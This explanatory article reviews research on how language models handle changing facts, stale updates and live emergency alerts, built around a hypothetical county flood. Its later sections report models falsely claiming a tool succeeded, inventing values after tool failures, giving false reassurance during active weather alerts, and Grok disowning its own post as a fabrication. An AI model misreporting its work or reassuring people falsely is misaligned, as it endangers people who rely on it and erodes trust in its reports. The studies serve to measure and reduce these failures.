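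This reconciliation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata tested only single blunt sentences, so the part about document quality rests on comparing other people's experiments. The models also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2024. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 31 models that were given false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models relied more on their training, but rewording the question could change a model's reliance on it by up to 95 points, so it makes little sense to describe a model as generally favoring its training or the text it is given.

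Few people outside Alder County have written about its evacuation zones, so these results suggest that a model should readily replace what it has learned about them with information from a document. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a keynote on several years of experiments, reports that the facts models were slowest to update from context were those that change often. Models might therefore be slow to accept an updated list of open shelters. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested mostly facts that never change, and concedes that the result may differ for facts that do. Augenstein adds that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document, compared with tests on real retrieved text.

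Models still give some outdated answers when they run real searches. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old page on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna still answered 93.5% of the direct questions correctly with its normal web search. Across all the models, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

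Supplying the page directly helped more. Gemma-4-31b, an open model from Google, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about footballers' clubs when it had to find the right page among search results, but none when the same page was already in the prompt. A much smaller model, qwen3-8b, improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8. Walters and colleagues then tracked the scores for each player's old and new clubs across the layers of qwen3-8b, using prompts that also asserted the old club. In the failed cases, the page influenced the calculation enough to put the new club ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few.

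### A newer fact that loses to an older one

Sometimes the newer fact is in the training data too, and the model still gives the older one. For example, the training text may contain ten years of articles about a company's former chief executive and only six months of articles about the new one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, use the term "parametric temporal conflict" for cases where a model prefers the old answer to a question without a date but the new answer once the question includes one.

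One study took 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, a public database, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. It tested four small open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each change, it compared the probabilities the models gave to the old and new names, first after "Who is the CEO of this company?" and then after "As of this date, who was the CEO?", with a date from the new person's term.

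In the conflicts the study found, putting a short date such as "In 2024:" before the plain question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. A model can use "2024" directly, but to use "current" it must first work out the present date.

The 61% to 81% is how often a differently worded date worked in cases where a date had already worked, not the share of outdated answers that a date will fix. Hossain and colleagues first discarded every case in which the model gave the new name too low a probability even with a date in the question, which left 28% to 66% of the changes. From these they kept only the cases in which the model favored the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one.

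The models preferred the old name in slightly more than half of all 8,746 changes. The selected conflicts made up about 13% of these cases for Llama-3.1-8B and about 2% for the smallest model. In many of the others, the newer fact may be missing from the weights, in which case no date can recover it. The figures also compare the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote freely, they often produced something other than a name, and no method consistently produced the newer name.

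A system that could detect these conflicts could add a date or run a search only when needed. Hossain and colleagues trained a small program to recognize a conflict from a model's internal activity during the plain question, then tested it on organizations and countries absent from its training data. Given one question with a conflict and one without, the program identified the one with the conflict between 47% and 66% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only 2% to 7% of the test questions had conflicts, so even a decent detector would raise many false alarms.

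A fixed list of risky facts wouldn't solve this either, because the conflicts differ from model to model. Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one of the four models, only six did so in all of them. Until detection improves, putting the date in every prompt is sensible. The drawback seems small, since adding the date left 93% to 98% of the models' other answers unchanged.

### Last year's zones and tonight's order

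In last year's Alder County plan, Mill Lane is in Zone C, where residents stay at home during a flood. At 9:40 tonight, the county orders everyone on Mill Lane to leave. A volunteer asks the assistant whether the families there have to leave.

If the order isn't in the context, the assistant has only the old plan and will probably answer no. Knowing the date can't supply the order, because the order was never in the training data. The date can help the model choose this year's plan over an older one if the training data contains both, and it gives the model a reason to search or abstain. The volunteer should therefore state the full date and time but not rely on them, since Luna endorsed the wrong chief executive even though it had the date.

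The volunteer should also paste in the order before asking for an opinion. If the question comes first, the assistant may answer that Mill Lane can stay, and then stick to that answer after reading the order. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, answering first made Claude and GPT-5.5 about 14 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, but only about five points less likely for the least-known facts. The zone for Mill Lane is surely one of those, so the benefit of pasting the order first is probably modest, but it takes no extra work. If the assistant has already given the wrong answer, starting a new conversation with the order at the top should avoid the problem, although none of these studies tested this.

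Telling the model which source to follow probably matters most. The volunteer could write: "The 9:40 p.m. order replaces the evacuation plan. Answer from the order. If it does not mention a street, say so." This rule is harder to apply when the context contains several orders from the same evening.

The last part of the instruction lets the model abstain. Luna endorsed false claims 17.5 points less often when Walters and colleagues required it to end with a verdict line, which could read "cannot verify". They also found that repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failed checks of fact sheets. It is therefore worth putting the question after a long order, or repeating it there.

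### When the document is false

Every document in the three-regimes study was a false sentence with no source, so Claude's 99.1% is also the rate at which it accepted a falsehood. If the volunteer pastes in a forwarded hoax saying that the county has lifted the order for Mill Lane, and presents it as the latest order, the assistant will follow it because of the same instruction that made it follow the real one.

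Training gives a model little protection against false documents here, because it helps the model reject them only when they contradict famous facts. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but acknowledges that nobody has tested how well this works against deliberate attacks. In a flood, the check could easily lead the model to accept the hoax and reject the genuine order, because the model's own knowledge puts Mill Lane in Zone C.

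Searching for more evidence helps, but it also brings in more pages that can mislead. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on difficult questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised the accuracy of the best model, GPT-5.4, from 49% to 70%. When they traced the remaining errors of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most common cause was conflicting information that misled a model after it had found the right evidence. Trusting the newest page doesn't reliably solve this, because a newer page may be about something slightly different. For example, a neighboring county's order from 9:50 is newer than Alder County's but does not apply to Mill Lane.

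*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. When the British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) tested several models, they gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had published its own corrections. A hoax about Mill Lane would be harder to catch than most of these, because no journalist or fact-checker will have written about it on the night of the flood. Someone has to phone the county office to confirm the message before entering it into the chat.

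## Why models lose track of a changing situation

The assistant in Alder County reported 60 free places at the fairgrounds even though it also had the newer message that the shelter was full. The two messages take up a few dozen tokens, and many context windows hold hundreds of thousands. A model receives all the text that fits in its window, but it may not use the right part.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations of about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens in which facts kept changing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer to only 15% of the questions. It had the whole conversation in its context, so lack of space can't explain the low score. The score is not typical, however, because the researchers had designed the questions as traps and switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

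### How entries compete for attention

To write the next token, a model draws on the earlier text through a mechanism called attention. It gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it seems, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The larger a token's share, the more it influences the next one. If each report counts as a single entry, the share of the right entry is:

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

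Here s* is the score of the right entry, and the s_j are the scores of the others. The exponential function, exp, turns each score into a weight, and each extra point of score multiplies the weight by about 2.7. The formula divides the right entry's weight by the total weight of all the entries.

If each stale entry scores 3 points below the current one, it gets about a twentieth of the current entry's weight. The current entry keeps 95% of the attention when there is one stale entry, about half when there are 20, and about 17% when there are 100, although its own score hasn't changed. Unrelated text takes much less attention. A thousand entries that each score 10 points below the current one take less than 5% in total.

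The share of attention in this simplified account is not the probability of a right answer, because a real model calculates attention many times, in many layers, and the scores vary with wording and position. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers.

Still, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found this kind of competition in real models. They changed the value of one variable repeatedly in a text and asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for the current value. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. The model was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without the changes.

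In a related test with dialogues, the model still held the current value internally when it answered with an old one. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in these cases. Artificially shifting attention towards the current value raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 42% to 89%. This is good evidence that the competition helps cause the errors. But a cruder version of the adjustment did almost nothing for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the explanation may be incomplete.

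### What happens as updates pile up

In psychology, proactive interference means that earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a classic memory test to measure it in language models. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". The value of each category, or key, changes many times, and the updates to different keys are mixed together. At the end, the model has to give the last value that appeared for each key.

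With 46 keys, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. By 400 updates per key, accuracy had dropped to zero for almost all the medium-sized models, while the largest ones remained more accurate.

Longer text could have caused this decline, so Wang and Sun also ran a version that kept the length fixed and varied only the number of keys in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to track two keys, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to track all 46. Giving 46 answers is harder in itself, so this isn't a pure test of interference, but length can't explain the difference. The result also suggests that an assistant would be more accurate if asked about one shelter at a time.

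In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They gave the models the same streams and asked for either the first value of each key or the latest. With three values per key, the models got about 94% right in both cases. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right but only 3% of the latest. In all 39 models, old values interfered with recall of new ones more than new values interfered with recall of old ones. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern.

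The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, tied for the best score on first values but came 35th on latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both. Results also varied between streams. With 200 or more updates, accuracy on the latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, so one successful trial on a long log is weak evidence that a model will handle the next one.

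When the model got the latest value wrong, it gave an earlier value of the same key in 56% of cases and no value in another 42%. It gave a value that appeared nowhere in the stream in only 0.2% of these errors, and in under 1% of the errors on first values. Over 97% of all wrong retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty. That figure includes missing answers, which a user would notice, but nothing in the response would alert the user to an old value.

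Wang and Sun found that models increasingly invented values at very high loads, though a county's incident log is unlikely to reach loads that high. Chattaraj and Raj excluded sessions in which a model returned fewer than half of the keys, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

### When nobody states the current value

Newer models are much better at simple replacements. When Guo and colleagues put 256 old values of one variable in the text, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 trials, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. A message that the fairgrounds shelter is now full is a simple replacement. "Move 15 people from the fairgrounds to the church" is harder, because it changes the number of people at two shelters without stating either new total.

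Guo and colleagues tested this harder case with invented warehouse and software-release logs. Each log listed 2,048 operations that could move items among 16 slots, and the model had to work out which item was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its failures, Claude reached the output limit before it answered. When given the final contents of the slots instead, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

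A small county won't log 2,048 transfers in a night, and the researchers didn't let the models run code, which could have replayed the transfers. On more ordinary purchasing and scheduling problems, with up to 96 instructions, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were unusable or missing, not based on old information. Leading models therefore seem to fail mostly on long chains of dependent changes.

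Log entries that take effect only after a later confirmation may also make a changing situation harder to track. Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 logs with such entries right, compared with 16 of 17 when each line included its own effect. The difference could be chance with so few cases, but writing the effect into each entry takes little effort. For example, "Route 9 reopened at 6:30" is easier to use than "the 5:15 request about Route 9 is approved".

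### Whether length itself does harm

Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from a text's length and how much from its content. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames the content, based on 126,473 trials with five small open models. In each trial, the model had to give the code stated in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Liu surrounded that sentence with either neutral filler, such as random words, or similar sentences about various nouns, some of which gave the river a different code.

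In one model, accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but fell to between 11% and 21% with competing sentences in texts of 8,000 tokens or more. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate the effect of contradictory sentences from that of merely similar ones, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other sentence gave a code for the river and 25% to 52% when at least one did. The share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the right code's probability fell, while text length explained at most 8%.

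The test exaggerates the damage from contradictions. As Liu describes it, nothing marks which of the river's codes is right, so even a careful human reader could only guess. The test therefore can't show whether a model would follow the later of two dated reports. This problem doesn't affect the result for neutral text.

Earlier work attributes the problem to input length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on math, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance dropped similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question.

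In one version of those experiments, the researchers hid the filler text from the model's attention but kept the gap it left in the position numbering. Liu repeated this and found that hiding the filler lowered accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was about 50% with the filler hidden and at least 96% with it visible. A likely reason is that such gaps don't occur in training.

This weakens the case that length itself reduces accuracy but doesn't rule it out. Liu's main task is a lookup, while many of the earlier tasks required reasoning. In Liu's test with exam questions, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's accuracy from 59% to 36%. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) also found in controlled tests that open models made less use of the same evidence when it was inside a long text than when they received it on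 its own.

The two positions are compatible if outdated reports cause most of the errors when a model looks up a fact, and the length of the log causes further errors when the model also has to reason, as in planning an evacuation. In that case, an office that has to shorten a log should remove outdated reports before small talk.

### Where the information sits

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at the beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". For simple lookups, this gap has nearly disappeared in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied with position by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4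 and 6.8 for the smallest model. The variation was often larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

The gap is wider when the task itself is in the middle. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school math problem among many others. When the surrounding problems came with solutions, an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, solved 96% of problems placed at the end of a 64,000-token text but only 8% of those placed in the middle. Of four newer flagship models from Chinese companies, three had gaps of at most four points, and the fourth lost 32 points.

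When the surrounding problems had no solutions, however, all four newer models did worse on problems in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the length. Unanswered problems look like the one the model is supposed to solve, so it may solve the wrong one. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but some can still confuse a request with the many similar ones around it. The same risk arises when a chat contains many pasted messages that each end with "Can you confirm how many beds are free?"

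In 8,000-token texts, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their normal accuracy. It worked less well at 64,000 tokens, where two of the four older models the researchers retested remained 10 to 12 points below normal.

### Forty revisions at the fairgrounds

Suppose the Alder County flood lasts into a second day, and by 6:40 p.m. shelter workers have revised the number of free places at the fairgrounds 40 times. The chat window now contains 41 figures, 40 of them out of date. If each outdated figure scores 3 points below the current one, as in the earlier example, the current figure gets about a third of the attention.

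The most thorough remedy is to keep the current state in a table outside the model, such as a spreadsheet. A volunteer updates the fairgrounds row whenever a new count arrives. For each question, the staff start a new conversation and give the model only the latest table, followed by the question.

| Item | Current state | Time of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairgrounds shelter | 12 free places | 6:40 p.m. | Shelter manager, by phone |
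| Church on Hill Road | Full | 6:20 p.m. | Volunteer at the door |
| Route 9 at the creek | Closed | 5:55 p.m. | Deputy at the scene |
| Quarry Road | Unknown | No report | None |

The time should show when somebody counted the places, not when the message arrived. Otherwise a count from 5:50 that arrives at 6:45 will replace a newer one. Staff can use the source to see whom to phone if two reports disagree. Quarry Road has a row even though nobody has reported on it, so the model doesn't have to detect that a report is missing.

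Times and sources are less useful if all 41 figures stay in the context. When Wang and Sun prompted models to identify where the answers were, the models correctly identified the end of the stream but were no better at retrieving the answers. Staff should therefore also remove superseded entries.

Fan and colleagues built a system called StateMem that does this. A model turns each message into short entries that record their source and, where available, their date. When a new entry replaces an old one, the software keeps the old one on file but withholds it from the model that answers questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the trap questions correctly from the full conversation and 36% with StateMem. Storing the entries without marking replacements gave a score of 17%, and marking them raised it to 30%, the largest gain from any single part of the system.

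StateMem was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. A volunteer with a row labeled "Fairgrounds shelter" has an easier job than StateMem, which has to work out from conversation which facts replace which. But a volunteer can also miss the indirect effects of a change. If the fire marshal lowers the fairgrounds' capacity by ten, the number of free places changes too, even if nobody sends a new count. StateMem flags entries that depend on a changed one, but the flags also cast doubt on facts that were still correct, and DeepSeek's overall accuracy was slightly higher without them.

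Some researchers want models to filter out superseded information themselves. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) adds a component that detects superseded entries and reduces the attention they receive. It achieved 97% accuracy with ten competing updates, while the alternatives stayed below 18%. But Xie's model had only 793,000 parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the smallest model in Liu's experiments, so it is too early to rely on this approach.

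Removing old entries can also discard information needed later. Answering "How fast is the fairgrounds filling up?" requires the earlier counts, so the staff should keep the full log and supply the relevant part when someone asks. Cutting text by its age or position is riskier. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that information in the middle may be essential even if a model has trouble using it. For example, the only message about the fairgrounds' wheelchair ramp may have arrived on the first evening. In Xia's more realistic tests, where questions required several documents, models did better with the full text than with a selection retrieved by software.

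If the old messages have to stay, the current state should come last, just before the question. When Guo and colleagues added a reminder of the current value there, the accuracy of seven small open models rose from 5–47% to 65–99%. The reminder should leave out the old figure. Moving an old value closer to the question, even labelled as out of date, raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of stale answers from 15% to 37%, although GPT-4o gave none. "Fairgrounds: 12 free places" is therefore safer than "Fairgrounds: 12 free places, down from 18".

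Another option is to restart a long conversation from a checked summary. In a small trial with four of the slot-tracking logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got none right from the full history, but got all four right when the researchers inserted an accurate statement of every slot's contents before the last 512 operations.

Telling a model to forget earlier updates helps only a little. When Wang and Sun inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy with 100 updates improved by less than 10 points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Simulating a fresh start with a fake exchange, in which the model seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier updates, worked better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. A new conversation removes the old entries altogether, so it should help at least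 as much.

Models can write such summaries themselves, with mixed results. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that search the web to answer difficult questions. When the open model GLM-4.7 kept its full history, it often gave up or offered a wrong answer it was unsure of, long before its context window was full. Replacing the history with a summary whenever it grew too long raised accuracy on one set of questions from 34% to 49%. But the model then used more than twice as many searches and page visits, and 42% of its attempts ended without an answer, up from none.

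A mistake in the summary is also harder to catch later. If the summary lists 21 free places at the fairgrounds instead of 12, nothing in the new conversation will contradict it. Someone should compare each row with the latest log entry, or phone the shelter manager, before staff close the old conversation.

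## Connecting the model to live warnings

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. That evening Grok, the chatbot on X, told a user that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves. "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe," it added, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) also reports that Grok told users the alerts were over.

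The official record is different. This timeline combines the bulletins from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) with a summary by its director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*.

| Hawaii time | Official status of Hawaii |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | Watch |
| 2:43 p.m. | Warning |
| 3:51 p.m. | Warning still in force |
| 7:10 p.m. | First waves arrive, warning still in force |
| 10:38 p.m. | Advisory, a lower level of alert |
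| 8:58 a.m. the next day | Advisory cancelled |

At 3:23 p.m. the warning was 40 minutes old, the first wave was almost four hours away, and a deep-ocean buoy had already confirmed a major tsunami. The water later rose 1.74 meters above its normal level at Kahului, on Maui. There were no reports of casualties or major damage, but anyone who returned to a harbor relying on Grok's answer would have done so during a warning.

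The true status was easy to find online. Four minutes after the false post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. The cause of the error is unknown because X did not answer a reporter's questions about it. However, alerts for different places were easy to confuse that day. At 3:23 p.m., Hawaii was under a warning, Guam under an advisory, and American Samoa under neither. That night, the center cancelled Guam's advisory one minute after lowering Hawaii's warning to an advisory.

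### Search results are not a live feed

Three weeks earlier, flash floods had killed at least 120 people in central Texas. X users asked Grok who was to blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misinformation is already a problem during natural disasters. AI chatbots aren’t helping*. Grok blamed President Trump's cuts to the weather agencies and gave the death toll as 24. After complaints, it called a screenshot of its own post "a fabrication", gave the toll as more than 43, and wrote that no evidence yet linked the cuts to the deaths. When asked a few days later whether the cuts had led to the deaths, ChatGPT answered no.

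The question of blame was political and still open, so the disagreement is weak evidence of how well chatbots handle current facts. The death tolls are better evidence. Each may have matched news reports at the time, but both were soon far too low, and a reader who saw only the number could not tell how old it was.

Chatbots can also miss a plain official notice. In June 2026 a thunderstorm diverted a flight bound for Dallas-Fort Worth to Memphis, and a passenger asked Google's Gemini whether there was a ground stop at Dallas, an order that holds flights on the ground. Gemini answered that "according to the latest information" there was none. The journalist in the next seat, who tells the story in KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray*, checked the Federal Aviation Administration's page, which showed that all flights in and out had stopped. Seconds later a flight attendant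 announced the same thing. This is one anecdote, and the order may have been only minutes old. But the passenger could not tell from "the latest information" whether Gemini's information was older than the announcement, and he seemed to trust Gemini over the flight attendant.

In all three cases the chatbot had, or appeared to have, access to recent information. A search returns pages about a warning, some of them hours old or about another place, whereas a live feed returns the warning itself, with separate fields for its area, status and expiry time. Software can check those fields before the model writes anything.

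### A replay of real weather alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often an assistant gives false reassurance and whether a live feed would prevent it, neither of which can be determined from incidents like these. The study grew out of a chance observation during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. Fadurudeen was comparing Stormwise, a preparedness assistant, with a version that received only the season and the current weather. The reduced version stated that there were no active alerts, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

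The service's public interface mainly provides current alerts, so Fadurudeen had to record them as they appeared. Over four days in October 2026, a computer checked 67 cities every ten minutes and stored each alert along with the local weather. The recordings yielded 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 in American cities with none, and 16 in foreign cities that the service doesn't cover.

Fadurudeen ran every case through five versions of the assistant, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of them, the model had to fill in a form with a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", and a list of steps to take. The fifth version sent the model only a question about how to prepare in that city. In all 69 cases with an alert in force, the model replied to this question by asking what the user was preparing for, so it offered neither reassurance nor help. The table covers the other four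 versions.

| Version | False reassurance, alert active | Any alarm, no alert active | Moderate alarm or higher, no alert active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormwise as shipped, with alerts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral prompt, with alerts | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Neutral prompt, without alerts | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Without alerts, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |

Supplying the alerts made the largest difference, cutting false reassurance from 26 of 69 answers to none with the same neutral prompt. In none of those 26 answers did the model deny outright that an alert existed, as it had in Tucson. It wrote that conditions were calm or that there was no immediate threat. Those statements could accurately describe the current weather, which was nearly all the information the model had, but a flood warning may concern rain that hasn't fallen yet.

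Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts, and to point to official sources, did not help. It made the admission in 12 of 69 answers and gave false reassurance in 31 others (44.9%), describing calm conditions or no immediate threat. The rate without the instruction was lower, at 37.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The two versions differed on only 23 cases, 14 against the instruction and 9 in its favor. Fadurudeen also counted any answer that both made the admission and gave reassurance as an admission, so the true rate of false reassurance may be higher.

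On quiet days, the model raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases under the neutral prompt even though it had the alert data, but 27 of the 28 were only "minor". This is probably because the form asks for a main concern and a list of steps. The versions without alerts were much worse, with nearly half of the quiet cases rated "moderate".

Stormwise's shipped prompt includes a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding only that sentence to the neutral prompt cut alarms on quiet days from 87.5% to 31.3%. However, removing it from the shipped prompt raised alarms only from zero to one case in 32. Something else in the shipped prompt must also prevent many of these alarms, but Fadurudeen did not identify it.

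Sources disagree about how much false alarms add to warning fatigue. Businger, a professor of atmospheric sciences in Hawaii, raised the concern that sirens that sounded during the tsunami on shores without waves could add to it. But Fadurudeen cites researchers who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that such fears may be exaggerated.

### How far the replay can be trusted

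Fadurudeen built Stormwise and was the only person who labeled the answers, which all came from one model. The alerts came from a few days in late October, with almost no tornado or hurricane warnings and none at the highest severity. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the period, so it missed many short warnings, including the flash flood warnings that leave people the least time to act.

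Fadurudeen also changed the labels after the first results. In a first pass with yes-or-no labels, Fadurudeen counted 6 of the shipped version's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance; three other calls had failed. Rereading showed that all six named the alert, though some played it down. Fadurudeen then wrote a seven-category scheme and relabeled everything, and the rate fell to zero.

That would be a serious problem if the main result depended on it. Fadurudeen published the count for every category, so readers can check. If every answer that played down the alert or addressed the wrong hazard also counts as false reassurance, the rates are 11% for the shipped version and 4% for the neutral prompt with alerts, against 75% for the neutral prompt without alerts and 68% with the instruction to disclose. The alerts still reduce false reassurance under this strict count, but the shipped version's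 rate of zero depends on the definition.

Automatic scoring would have given the wrong answer about disclosure by making the instruction look very effective. A program that searched for telltale phrases put false reassurance at 21.7% without the instruction and 5.8% with it, but it found only 4 of the 57 cases that Fadurudeen found by reading. An office that tests its own assistant should therefore read the answers.

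### Why an instruction to be transparent can fail

A similar instruction worked well in another recent experiment. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool, meaning a program the model uses to fetch data or take an action, had already failed. For example, an attachment was missing or a web page had timed out. Across 3,600 answers, the study counted how often a model claimed a success that it had no evidence for.

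With an ordinary prompt, the rate was 22.8%. An instruction to make no unsupported claims and to disclose the limitation reduced it to 9.3%. Requiring four labeled fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%.

Fadurudeen offers no explanation for the conflict beyond the differences in setup. The most important difference is probably that Zhu and colleagues showed the model the failure every time, while the weather assistant without alerts received ordinary weather data with the alerts left out and no error message.

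Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much an error message affects a model's honesty. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to tools that never returned a usable value. With their standard prompt, every answer was honest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but blacked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest: the model invented a value, passed on the unusable one as if it were real, or made up a reason for withholding it.

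Longer tasks produce the same pattern. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models and interfered with one tool result per task. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it was an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates detection, because the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. Asking two Claude models to check every result left their detection of wrong values at about 60%. This is the closest parallel to the weather study, because an instruction to be careful gives the model no new evidence. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models and likewise found that tampering with a tool's output did more damage than interfering with any other stage of its use.

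User pressure may also explain part of the conflict. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims of success reached 85% when the user insisted on a definite choice. They were also common when the user asked the model to hide the failure, but close to zero without pressure. An instruction to be honest can offset that kind of pressure, but no user was pressuring the weather assistant.

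The required answer format probably matters too. When Sethi and colleagues had the model mark the retrieval as OK or FAILED on a line before each answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. With only an added instruction to verify the result, the rate was 6.5%. The weather form had no entry for "not checked", so the model had to choose a severity, and even "none" implies that somebody checked.

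Nobody has tried the status line or the four fields on Fadurudeen's cases, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. Both experiments used only broken tools, so they don't measure how often a model reports a failure when the tool worked. An assistant that says alerts are unavailable when it has a valid flood warning would also do harm.

Models also make mistakes with tools that work. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, and made the tools return values that differed from what a model would probably remember. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86% of cases. It failed to call the tool in 12%, ignored the result in about 2% and invented details in 0.1%. Failing to call the tool was the most common error for 18 of the 19 models. Soni didn't test an instruction to be transparent, but these figures suggest that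 ordinary software should fetch the alerts for every question, as Stormwise does, rather than leave the decision to the model.

### From the user's location to the answer

Suppose a resident of Mill Lane in Alder County asks a weather assistant whether there is a flood warning. The software first has to work out where the resident is. If it uses the center of the nearest town, it can miss a warning that covers only the land along the creek. It can also pick the wrong place, for instance when someone in another state asks for a parent on Mill Lane. If the answer names the place, the user can notice the mistake.

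Next, the software requests the alerts for that place from the official source. Some agencies have made this easy. For example, MET Norway, the Norwegian weather service, offers its alerts directly as a tool for AI systems. But an official source can still cover the wrong place. During the 2025 tsunami, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center published a separate series of messages for other countries, and *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) directed readers in Hawaii to the messages for their own coast. An assistant connected to the international series would have had genuine bulletins that did not give Hawaii's status.

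The request can also fail. A tutorial for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, shows programmers how to build a weather-alert tool. In one version of the tutorial, the tool returns "Unable to fetch alerts or no alerts found." when a request fails. It returns a different message when the service replies that there are no alerts, so the ambiguous message appears only when the check has failed. A model that relies on the second half of that message will tell the resident there is no warning. The current version raises an error instead, a kind of failure that models report accurately. But the older wording has spread, and Glama's *get_alerts* page lists a community-made tool that still uses it.

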